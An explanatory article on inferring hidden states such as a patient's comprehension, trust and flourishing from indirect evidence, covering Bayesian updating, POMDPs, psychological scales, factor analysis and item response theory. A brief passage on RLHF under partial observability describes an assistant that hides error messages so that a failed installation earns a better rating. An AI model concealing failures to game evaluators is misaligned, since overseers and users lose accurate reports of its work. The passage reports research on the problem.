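# How AI systems infer trust, comprehension and flourishing from indirect evidence

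## What is a hidden state, and why would an AI system need to infer one?

A hidden state is a condition that matters to a decision but that the decision-maker cannot observe. For example, a doctor who cannot see an infection takes the patient's temperature, and a teacher who cannot see whether a class has followed a proof sets an exercise. AI systems that talk to people have the same difficulty, because whether their help was any good often depends on the person's state of mind or on how their life goes afterwards.

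Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to explain a new medicine to a patient, who should take two tablets twice a day. The patient types "Yes, I understand", and the assistant must either end the conversation or continue. It cannot see whether she understood or whether she will be better off in six months. It also cannot see whether she trusts it to the right degree, which means enough to follow sound instructions but not so much that she would believe it over her pharmacist when it is wrong. It has only some text and perhaps a click on a rating button.

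Human doctors get misled in the same way. In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, an interview study, one doctor recalled asking a man with diabetes to add metformin to the glipizide he already took. Three months later, the man's blood sugar was still high. When asked whether he'd had any problems with the metformin, he truthfully said no. But he had stopped taking the glipizide because he thought the metformin was meant to replace it.

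### Constructs, indicators and error

Comprehension, trust and being better off are constructs, which are theoretical attributes that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as examples, and points out that measuring a construct means inferring it from observable properties that seem related to it. These properties are indicators. The patient's yes and her account of the instructions in her own words are both indicators of comprehension.

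Some indicators take a lot of work to create. In *A primary care, electronic health record-based strategy to promote safe drug use*, the protocol for a trial of safer prescribing, research assistants give each patient a tray with 24 compartments, one for each hour of the day, and coloured beads that represent pills. The patient lays out a day's medicines, and the assistants code the result as correct or incorrect. The researchers infer the patient's comprehension, which they can't observe directly, from where the beads are.

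A statistical model represents the construct with a latent variable. For the patient, the simplest version is a variable U that equals 1 if she understands the instructions and 0 if she does not. This is crude, because a patient can understand one part of the instructions and not another. Among 400 hospital patients in *Misunderstanding of dosing regimen instructions among patients with chronic diseases receiving polypharmacy*, 21% got the amount wrong and 38.5% the frequency, but under 4% the duration. Still, one yes-or-no variable is enough for the arithmetic below.

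The usual assumption is that the hidden state produces its indicators. *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) describes this as reflective measurement, in which a change in the latent variable causes the indicators to change, and uses trust as its example. To infer the state, a system therefore has to reason backwards from the indicators to what produced them. This requires a measurement model, which is a stated relation between the latent variable and its indicators, including their error.

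Measurement error is the gap between what an indicator records and the true state. Jacobs and Wallach begin with a person's height, where each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

reading = h + ε

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average gets closer to h as more readings are taken. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles will not remove that bias.

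"Yes, I understand" is weak evidence that someone understands. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on the quality of health care, warns clinicians that patients are likely to answer yes whether they understand or not. According to AHRQ's *Tool: Teach-Back*, some patients only think they understand, and others are embarrassed to admit that they are confused. In both cases, taking the answer at face value overestimates comprehension. An AI assistant that asks the same question again will probably get a second yes and learn very little.

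A proxy is an observable quantity that a system optimises in place of the outcome wanted. Suppose the clinic's developers score the assistant by the share of conversations that end in a yes. The yes is now a proxy, although it is the same word that served as an indicator a moment ago. What has changed is its use: the system now pursues the answer as well as reading it. (The measurement literature often uses "proxy" more loosely, for any observable stand-in for a construct.)

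In a well-known example that Jacobs and Wallach retell, some American health systems use models to pick patients for extra-care programmes, aiming to reach those with the greatest needs. Because needs are harder to measure than costs, many of these models predict costs instead. But a patient with poor access to care has lower costs than an equally sick patient with good access. Only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black, which is hard to reconcile with the known racial disparities in American health.

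A system can contain a measurement model that nobody has written down. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that every predictive model in a decision system rests on an assumption, often unstated, about how the recorded data relate to the real target. For example, an assistant that ends the conversation the first time the user says yes is treating that answer as the hidden state itself.

### From an answer to a belief

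A more careful system keeps a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given the evidence so far. This distribution is called a belief, a technical term that doesn't imply the system has a mind. If there are only two states, the probability that the patient understands is enough to specify the belief.

Bayes' rule changes that number when evidence arrives. Every figure in the following calculation is invented. Before the patient answers, the probability that she understands is 0.60. Of patients who understand, 95% say "Yes, I understand"; of those who do not, 70% say it too. Imagine 1,000 such patients. Of the 600 who understand, 570 say yes, and of the 400 who do not, 280 say yes. That makes 850 yeses, of which 570 are right:

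P(understands | yes) = (0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.85 ≈ 0.67

So the yes has moved the belief from 0.60 to 0.67, which is hardly anything. Now suppose that the assistant instead asks the patient to explain the instructions in her own words. A correct restatement comes from 85% of those who understand and from 15% of those who do not:

P(understands | correct restatement) = (0.85 × 0.60) / (0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40) = 0.51 / 0.57 ≈ 0.89

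A correct restatement is much better evidence of understanding than a yes, even though people who understand are less likely to give a correct restatement (85%) than to say yes (95%). The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a response is from someone who understands than from someone who does not. That ratio is about 5.7 for a correct restatement and about 1.4 for a yes.

A "no" would lower the probability of understanding to 0.20 and a failed restatement would lower it to 0.21, so either one is strong evidence that the patient does not understand. But of the 400 patients who do not understand, only 120 say no, while 340 fail the restatement. The yes-or-no question would work well enough if these patients were more willing to say no.

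The prior is plausible, since 197 of the 400 patients (49%) in *Misunderstanding of dosing regimen instructions* had all their dosage instructions right. The 15% is less reliable. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) describes how Terry Davis and colleagues showed five labelled bottles to 395 patients at three American clinics and asked how they would take each medicine. They then asked the patients who had correctly stated one of the instructions, to take two tablets by mouth twice daily, to count out a day's pills. According to HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients*, 70.7% of the patients with low literacy stated this instruction correctly. Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006) reports that only a third of that group could work out what it meant in practice.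 The most common mistake was to count out two pills a day.

Those two figures imply that more than half of the low-literacy patients who could not count out the dose had still stated it correctly. If 0.55 replaces 0.15 in the calculation above, a correct restatement raises the belief only to 0.70, barely more than a yes does.

This comparison is a little unfair to restatement, because the patients had the bottle in front of them and could read the label aloud, but AHRQ tells clinicians to insist on the patient's own words and to treat parroting as a warning sign. It also recommends having patients demonstrate the dose, because many who state it correctly then get it wrong when handling the pills. Still, although the rule of inference is exact, its answer is only as accurate as the error rates that go into it.

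### What nobody can see, and what nobody happened to see

Suppose that two weeks later the patient skips an evening dose and the assistant does not know. The missed dose is as hidden from the assistant as her comprehension was, but it is an event that someone in the kitchen would have seen, and a pill count or an electronic bottle cap could have recorded it. Comprehension is a state that nobody can observe directly, not even the patient's family. The tray and beads give a researcher better evidence of it, but they are still only an indicator.

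This difference determines what a developer can do about errors. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists who use AI to turn text and images into data, distinguishes uncertainty in defining a construct from uncertainty in observing it once defined. Missed doses are easy to define, and nearly all the difficulty is in observing them. A developer can check a random sample of the system's guesses against pill counts and learn how often it errs, even if the guesses are badly biased.

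Trust and comprehension can't be checked against a direct measure such as a pill count. A researcher has to use theory to predict what the construct should correlate with and what it should differ from, then test whether the scores fit those predictions. A score is valid if it measures what it is named for, and *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) stresses that showing this takes evidence, since a definition alone cannot establish it.

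The patient's condition in six months is hard to classify on both counts. Her blood pressure will be measurable with a cuff, but being "better off" is a construct. Neither exists yet when the assistant has to decide.

Unseen events matter especially when developers train systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well on the reward model.

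Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that evaluators could see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about the events behind them, and tends to prefer whichever course of events looks better on average under that belief. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. If she optimistically assumes it left the computer alone, she will rate a hidden failure above a visible one.

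An evaluator comparing two transcripts of the medicine conversation is in much the same position. Both patients said yes, and neither transcript shows that one of them later missed doses. The evaluator may overestimate how well the patients understood, as doctors sometimes do. The review *Teach-back* cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could recall it correctly.

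### Acting while the state stays hidden

So far the assistant has received one answer and updated once. In practice it keeps acting, and its actions can change the patient's state as well as reveal it. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot that has a map of an office building but doesn't know where on the map it is, because its wheels slip and some corridors look like corners. The model has five main parts, each with an example in the patient case.

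| Part | Meaning | In the patient case |
|---|---|---|
| States | The conditions the world may be in | She understands, or she does not |
| Actions | What the system can do | Explain again, ask for a restatement, end the conversation |
| Transitions | How probable each next state is, given the present state and the action | The chance that a second explanation works |
| Observations | What the system receives, with its probability given the action and the resulting state | A yes, a correct restatement, a wrong one |
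| Reward | The value of taking each action in each state | High for ending when she understands, low for ending when she does not, a small cost for each further question |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. "Partially observable" means that the system receives observations instead of the state itself.

After each action and observation, the system updates its belief in two steps. First, it accounts for the action by computing a new probability for each state. It does this by adding up the probabilities of reaching that state from every possible previous state, each weighted by how probable the previous state was. Then it applies the Bayesian update described earlier, multiplying each state's new probability by how likely that state was to produce the observation and rescaling the results so that they sum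 to one.

Suppose the patient's first restatement is wrong, which leaves the belief that she understands at 0.21. The assistant explains again, this time with a picture of a morning and an evening dose. Assume, with another invented number, that half of those who had not understood now do. This raises the belief to 0.60 before the patient says anything more. She then restates the instructions correctly, and it rises to 0.90. That last figure may be too high because it relies on the earlier error rates, and someone who has just heard the answer can more easily repeat it without understanding it. The model can account for this, because the probability of an observation may depend on the preceding action.

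Kaelbling and colleagues explain why a system generally can't just act on the most probable state. "She understands" is the most probable state whether its probability is 0.67 or 0.89, but an assistant that ends the conversation at 0.67 is wrong about one time in three, compared with about one time in ten at 0.89. If a medicine is dangerous in the wrong dose, that difference might well be reason enough to ask again. A system that keeps track of the belief also doesn't need to store the whole conversation, since a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state.

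A POMDP treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way. Asking the patient for a restatement takes up her time, gives the assistant information, and may help her remember the dose. Whether a question is worth asking depends on all three effects.

Hidden states also arise outside robotics. The survey chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists medical treatment planning and spoken dialogue systems among the applications. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) uses a hidden state made up of the condition of the outside system and the internal state of the person receiving the advice. That internal state may include how the person interprets the situation and how open they are to an AI's suggestions. The AI observes what the person does with each recommendation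 and keeps a belief about what it can't observe.

To find the best recommendations, however, their AI needs an accurate model of how the person's internal state changes and how that state affects what the person does in response to advice. Nobody has such a model of a real patient, so Dave and colleagues also work out how much worse the results can be when a system plans with an approximate model, which it would have to learn from what people say and do.

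## What are trust, comprehension and flourishing, and how are they measured in people?

Researchers disagree about how to define trust, comprehension and flourishing. The definitions matter because the evidence for a hidden state depends on what that state is. Psychologists have measured all three in people for decades, mostly with questionnaires, and AI researchers often borrow the definitions and the questionnaires.

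### Trust

In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. They thought this willingness depends on how a person judges the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. The patient from the clinic might wonder whether the assistant knows about medicines, is honest with her, and has her interests at heart.

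In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People base this trust on information about the agent's performance (how well it does the job), its process (how it does the job) and its purpose (why its designers built it). *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) adopts Lee and See's definition.

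In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) consider only the performance part of trust. In their experiments a person and a robot arm clear a table together, and they assume that trust depends mainly on whether the robot seems able to do the task, since nobody expects it to deceive them. That's reasonable for a robot arm, but Zahedi and colleagues complain that computational models usually reduce trust to reliability in this way, although people may also distrust a system that succeeds by methods they don't understand or pursues goals they don't share. If the patient suspects that the clinic's assistant steers people towards cheaper medicines, a long record of accurate answers may not reassure her.

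Trust in Lee and See's sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, and the same attitude can lead to different behaviour when the stakes differ. The scoring in Chen and colleagues' task makes this easy to work out. If the person lets the robot pick up a sealed water bottle, the team earns 1 point for a success and loses nothing if the robot drops it. A wine glass earns 3 points, but a broken one costs 9. If the person steps in and moves the object, the team gets 0. For someone who thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, leaving the glass to it is worth

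3p − 9(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. For the bottle, any p above zero will do. So a person who gives the robot a 70% chance with either object should let it take the bottle and stop it from taking the glass. Someone who watched only the bottle would probably conclude that this person trusts the robot, and someone who watched only the glass would conclude the opposite.

Researchers measure the attitude itself with questionnaires. Bonnie Muir's, which Chen and colleagues use, has four questions: how predictable the system is, how far the person can count on it, how much faith they have that it will cope in future, and how much they trust it overall. Both the answers and the resulting trust score run from 1 to 7. The scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 has 12 statements, also rated from 1 to 7. Some express trust ("I am confident in the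 system") and others distrust ("I am wary of the system"). Researchers reverse the distrust ratings before averaging them all into a single score.

A high score on either scale doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. Zahedi and colleagues define the appropriate level of trust as a match between the person's estimate of the chance that the system will meet a particular standard and the actual chance. If the patient thinks the assistant gets 95% of dosage questions right and the true figure is 80%, she trusts it too much. But a 5.5 on Muir's scale isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the assistant's success rate. To study calibrated trust, researchers have to ask people to estimate the success rate, or watch whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

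Those two methods can give different results. Suppose the patient correctly believes that the assistant is right 80% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong. Her estimate is accurate, but she will still follow the bad advice along with the good.

### Comprehension

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in arguing that understanding is an ability rather than something in a person's head. Someone who understands a thing can make correct inferences about it, including about what would happen if circumstances were different. They can show this by controlling, predicting or explaining it, and the more cases they can handle, the deeper their understanding.

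Other philosophers say that understanding involves having a mental model. Ylikoski accepts that such a model may well produce the ability, but points out that people judge whether the model is correct by what its owner can do. If he is right, a good comprehension test measures comprehension more directly than a trust questionnaire measures trust, because the test-taker has to use part of the ability being tested. The test still covers only part of that ability. For example, a patient who counts out one day's pills correctly may not know what to do after missing a dose.

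Different tests sample different parts of the ability:

- **Recall.** The patient repeats the instruction, and the tester counts how many of the facts she gets right. Many of the low-literacy patients in Davis's study passed this test and then could not count out the dose.
- **Transfer to a new problem.** She applies the instruction to a case that nobody mentioned, such as how many tablets to pack for three days away. At two tablets twice a day, the answer is 12, and she can't get it by parroting the label.
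- **Self-explanation.** She explains in her own words why the instruction makes sense, for example why she shouldn't take all four tablets at breakfast. Raters compare her answer with a list of points it should contain.

Judging people's understanding by their explanations can lead a tester to underestimate or overestimate it. Ylikoski notes that some people can do a thing without being able to put their knowledge into words. Others may work out the answer for the first time while explaining it, so the test partly creates the understanding it was meant to detect.

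Asking people how well they understand is easy, but the sense of understanding is a feeling, and Ylikoski describes it as a fallible indicator of the ability. Following the psychologist Frank Keil, he says the feeling helps people decide when to stop looking for more information. This is useful in everyday life, where nobody has time to understand everything, but when the patient says "I understand", the assistant may learn only that she is ready to stop asking.

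### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested the feeling of understanding directly in a series of experiments. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account.

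Participants rated their initial understanding again after each of these steps. According to Ylikoski, the ratings dropped strongly with each step, and participants were often shocked by how little they knew. This overestimate of one's own causal knowledge is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, calculated from two of the original studies. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before the explanation was higher than about 69% of the ratings after it. The effect is moderate and seems robust. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) registered their plans in advance and found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total.

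The illusion mainly concerns how things work. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. "Two tablets twice a day" is a procedure, so the illusion gives little reason to expect the patient to overrate her grasp of the dose, and the evidence that patients get doses wrong has to be judged separately. There is more reason to doubt her if she says she understands how the drug works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer a question about how something works as if it were the easier question of how to operate it.

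The drop in ratings may not come from people noticing the particular gaps in their knowledge, though. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain a zipper can't have taught them anything about snow, so it may have made them more modest about everything. If so, the lower rating isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

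Comparing ratings with test results avoids this problem. In the international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty and effective medical drugs*, over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change. When asked to pick the scientifically accepted definition and explanation from three options each, only 41% got both right, and some of those had presumably guessed. The gap was smaller for poverty, which over 60% said they could explain and 47% got right on the test.

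It is less certain why people overestimate their understanding. They might rate what they think they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor found in earlier work that the illusion was larger for topics where knowledge seemed socially desirable, but they did not find that effect in their 2024 experiment with 255 students. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another possible cause, that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. For example, a patient who can reopen the assistant at any time may count its knowledge as her own.

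### Flourishing

Philosophers have three main families of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over suffering. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, whether or not that feels good. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person even if the person neither wants nor enjoys them.

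Suppose the patient's medicine lowers her blood pressure but makes her drowsy and irritable, and what she wants most is to live to see her granddaughter graduate. A hedonist would track how she feels from day to day and count the drowsiness against the medicine. A desire theorist would find out what she wants and whether the medicine makes it more likely, which can't be determined from a record of her moods. An objective-list theorist would look at her health and relationships, and could get some of the evidence from a blood pressure cuff or her family. If the assistant tracked only her mood, its data would show that the medicine had harmed her.

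The standard scales correspond loosely to these theories. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) comes closest to hedonism. Respondents rate how much each of 20 words for feelings, such as "excited" and "attentive", applies to them. The Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS), which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The SWLS is perhaps closest to a desire theory, because people judge their lives by their own standards, but a person can be satisfied without getting what they wanted, or get it and still be dissatisfied.

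Diener and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in answers to the five statements, which suggests that the statements measure one thing. Total scores also correlate with answers to single questions about life as a whole. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* gives correlations of 0.62 and 0.66 with Cantril's ladder, on which people place their lives between the worst and best possible.

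Scores agree less closely with evidence from outside the questionnaire. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes one of the original checks, which compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from an extended interview about how active and self-directed they remained. The correlation was 0.43. That is adequate by the standards of the field, but it means the scores and interview ratings share less than a fifth of their variance (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

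Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, takes a broader approach. He defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, who build a benchmark for AI systems on his work, set out his domains and the questions behind them:

| Domain | What respondents rate |
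|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | How satisfied they are with life as a whole; how happy or unhappy they usually feel |
| Mental and physical health | Their overall mental health; their overall physical health |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether they understand their purpose in life; whether the things they do are worthwhile |
| Character and virtue | Whether they act to promote good in all circumstances; whether they can give up some happiness now for more later |
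| Close social relationships | Whether they are content with their friendships and relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
| Financial and material stability | How much they worry about monthly living expenses; how much they worry about safety, food or housing |

Respondents answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10. VanderWeele chose the first five domains because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. People don't value money for its own sake, but he adds it in a longer version of the measure because it may help them keep flourishing.

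Nearly all the evidence for this apparently objective list is self-report. That may be enough for health, since doctors can also examine people. Character is harder to measure this way, because a selfish person may sincerely report acting for the good in all circumstances, and the people who could correct that report are those who live with them.

Researchers also disagree about which domains to include. VanderWeele considers a religious community a pathway to flourishing, like family or work, and not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues add faith and spirituality as a seventh domain. An atheist with good health and close friends could score high on VanderWeele's list and much lower on theirs.

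### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest project to use this approach is the Global Flourishing Study, a $43.4 million collaboration between the Harvard program, Baylor University's Institute for Studies of Religion, Gallup and the Center for Open Science. It follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries over time, with questions about their well-being and their social, economic and religious circumstances.

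Hilliard and colleagues cite an early result that, averaged across countries, life evaluation, life satisfaction and happiness were highest among older people, married people, retired people, more educated people, and those who attended religious services more than once a week. Adults who had attended services regularly as children also reported higher well-being.

These associations have several possible explanations. Marriage may make people happier, or happier people may be more likely to marry. The findings about childhood depend on what adults remember, and contented adults may remember childhood differently. Because researchers survey the same people repeatedly, they can at least see whether a change in someone's circumstances came before or after a change in their answers. The averages also rely on a 7 meaning much the same in every country.

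### Does validation skip the question of what well-being is?

Alexandrova and Haybron accept in principle the usual way of validating a scale, which is to check that its items are statistically consistent with one another and that its scores correlate as theory predicts. They object that in practice researchers avoid the theoretical question of which correlations a good measure of well-being ought to have. In this field nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else, and there is a familiar saying to fit any result ("money buys happiness", "money doesn't buy happiness"). Two scales can therefore both pass even if one gets the relationships wrong.

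Some researchers prefer life-evaluation scales to measures of feeling because life evaluations respond more strongly to income, governance and freedom. But Diener and colleagues found in 2010 that measures of feeling were more closely related to whether people had been treated with respect, had friends to count on, or had learned something new the day before. Which scale is better depends on which of these things matter more to how well a life goes. If hedonism is true, income might do little for well-being, and statistics can't rule that out.

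Alexandrova and Haybron also criticise how PANAS was developed. Its developers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The resulting scale includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and tranquillity, which seem far more important to whether someone is happy. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to assess normative validity as well, meaning how far a measure respects what is important about the construct.

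Alexandrova and Haybron observe that researchers use both life evaluation scales and feeling scales as general measures of how well people are doing. They grant that the scales have different immediate targets, which some take to mean that the two measure separate constructs, need not agree, and are not really in dispute. But a government or developer that uses one of them as a general measure has taken a side in the dispute.

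Psychologists also say that they aren't trained to build theories of well-being and are safer relying on results that others can observe and reproduce. That is a fair description of their skills, but someone still has to choose which feelings go on the list.

The most serious difficulty with the proposal is that philosophers have not agreed on a theory of well-being either. Alexandrova and Haybron admit this, and ask only that validation papers discuss the matter at least briefly and that it count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes its construct important. That would rule out few scales, but it would make the value judgements visible. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova argues more generally that scientists need principles for making such judgements properly, and shouldn't try to remove them from claims about well-being, because the definition of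 well-being already rests on one.

### How the three states compare

| | How fast it can change | Who can report it | Nearest thing to a direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | After a single success or failure | The person; others see only reliance | None for the attitude; for calibration, the person's estimate of the system's success rate against its actual record |
| Comprehension | Within one explanation, and it can fade | The person, unreliably; a tester, more reliably | A task that requires the knowledge, such as counting out a day's pills |
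| Flourishing | Moods within hours, most other parts over months or years | The person; friends and family for some parts | None for the whole; medical tests for physical health |

An assistant can check comprehension while the patient is still there. It can ask about trust just as quickly, but the answer may soon be out of date. Trust also depends on when mistakes happen. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which early robot failures lowered trust far more than later ones, so two patients who have seen the same number of errors may trust the assistant to different degrees.

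Delay is the main obstacle to measuring how a conversation affects the patient's flourishing. By the time a survey could detect an improvement in her life, she may have changed jobs, lost a friend or started another medicine, and her answers alone won't show how much of the change was due to a conversation six months earlier.

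## How does a statistical model get from indicators to a hidden state?

The earlier calculations about the patient used invented error rates. A real system has to estimate them from data, but comprehension has no direct measure, so statisticians look at how the indicators correlate across many people. If patients who restate an instruction correctly also tend to count out the right number of pills, one plausible explanation is that both depend on whether they understood the instruction. A latent-variable model expresses that explanation in equations and estimates the error rates from the pattern of results.

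### One factor behind three scores

Suppose the clinic gives several hundred patients three tests on their medicines. The first sets new problems, such as how many tablets to pack for a trip. The second asks for an explanation in the patient's own words, and the third tests recall. The clinic rescales each set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then fits the one-factor model, which underlies much of psychological measurement according to VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*:

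Xᵢ = λᵢF + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a patient's score on test i, and F is the latent variable, which statisticians call a factor, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading λᵢ (lambda) measures how strongly the test is related to F. The error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, and the model assumes it is independent of F and of the other tests' errors.

Because the errors are independent, F is the only thing that two tests share, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Say that problems and explanation correlate at 0.56, problems and recall at 0.48, and explanation and recall at 0.42. Then

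λ₁λ₂ = 0.56, λ₁λ₃ = 0.48, λ₂λ₃ = 0.42

The lecture slides in University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2015) show how to separate the loadings. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels everything except λ₁²:

λ₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8

The same step for the other two tests gives λ₂ = 0.7 and λ₃ = 0.6. The clinic can now estimate how closely each test follows F, although nobody has observed F in any patient. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from F, so the problems are the best measure of F at 64% and recall is the worst at 36%.

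Adding the three scores together gives a better measure than any one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the statistics of testing, define reliability as the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the observed score. In the sum, F has a total loading of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 and contributes a variance of 2.1² = 4.41. The errors contribute 0.36 + 0.51 + 0.64 = 1.51. The reliability is therefore

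4.41 / (4.41 + 1.51) ≈ 0.74

The clinic needed separate scores to work this out, because they act as repeated measurements of the same thing. A patient's total alone doesn't show how much of it is error.

A reliability of 0.74 leaves a lot of doubt about any one person. If a patient scores one standard deviation above average on all three tests, and F and the errors follow bell curves, the model's estimate of her F is 1.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. She could easily be anywhere from barely above average to the top 2% of patients.

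### Why two indicators are not enough

If the clinic drops the recall test, it has one correlation left and two loadings to find:

λ₁λ₂ = 0.56

Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 fit this equation, but so do 1 and 0.56, which would make the problems a perfect test, and 0.56 and 1, which would make the explanation a perfect test. Data from a million more patients would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but wouldn't help the clinic choose between these pairs. The loadings are therefore not identifiable. *Overview of full SEM*, course notes from PSU Psychology, compares this problem to solving a + b = 6, which has infinitely many solutions.

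An analyst can assume that both tests are equally good, which makes each loading about 0.75, but the loadings then depend on that assumption. Someone who already knows how one indicator relates to the hidden state can use that to solve for the other. A textbook chapter with the same title as the slides, University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, explains that two indicators are also enough if the model has a second factor with two indicators and the two factors correlate.

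With three indicators there are three equations for three unknowns, so the model reproduces the correlations exactly unless a loading comes out above 1, which is impossible. This means that a perfect fit with three indicators is hardly evidence for the model. A fourth test changes that, because it brings six correlations for only four loadings. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The six correlations then have to satisfy

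r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃ = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the products must be equal. If they differ by more than chance allows, one factor with independent errors cannot explain the scores.

### Right and wrong answers

The one-factor model is meant for scores that vary continuously, and a single question usually gives only a right or wrong answer. Item response theory handles this by modelling the probability of a correct answer. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, write its two-parameter version as

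P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The latent variable θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as θ passes b. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

Suppose the question about packing tablets has b = 0.5 and a = 1.5. A patient with θ = 1 answers correctly with probability sigmoid(1.5 × 0.5) = sigmoid(0.75) ≈ 0.68, and a patient with θ = −0.5 does so with probability 0.18. If a were 3, the probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.05, and the answer would better distinguish between the two kinds of patient.

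A system estimates θ from the answers by applying Bayes' rule, as before. In a simplified example, patients have one of three equally common levels, −1, 0 or 1, and one patient correctly answers an easy question (b = −1) and a hard one (b = 1), both with a = 1.5. The chance of getting both right is 0.50 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02 at the lowest level, 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.15 at the middle level and 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.48 at the highest. Rescaling these chances to sum to one gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.23 and 0.73 for the three levels.

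Because the model separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the person, two patients can answer different questions and still get estimates on the same scale. In their review, Chen and Li call this a main advantage over older methods based on total scores. It allows each question to be chosen based on the answers so far, which would suit an assistant whose patient will tolerate only a couple of questions.

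Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter, because even someone who knows nothing will sometimes guess right. For the international survey question that offered three definitions of climate change, that parameter would be about one in three.

Researchers now apply the same mathematics to AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve to put AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, but acknowledges that one number can't really capture what a model can do.

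The curve always rises with θ, which makes sense for comprehension but not for every hidden state, since a patient can trust an assistant too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues handle a similar problem in AI systems by multiplying a rising sigmoid by a falling one, so that success is likely only within a band. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff ($15), and a system that is too cautious or too reckless will miss it. A curve like this would probably suit a test of trust in which the patient has to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

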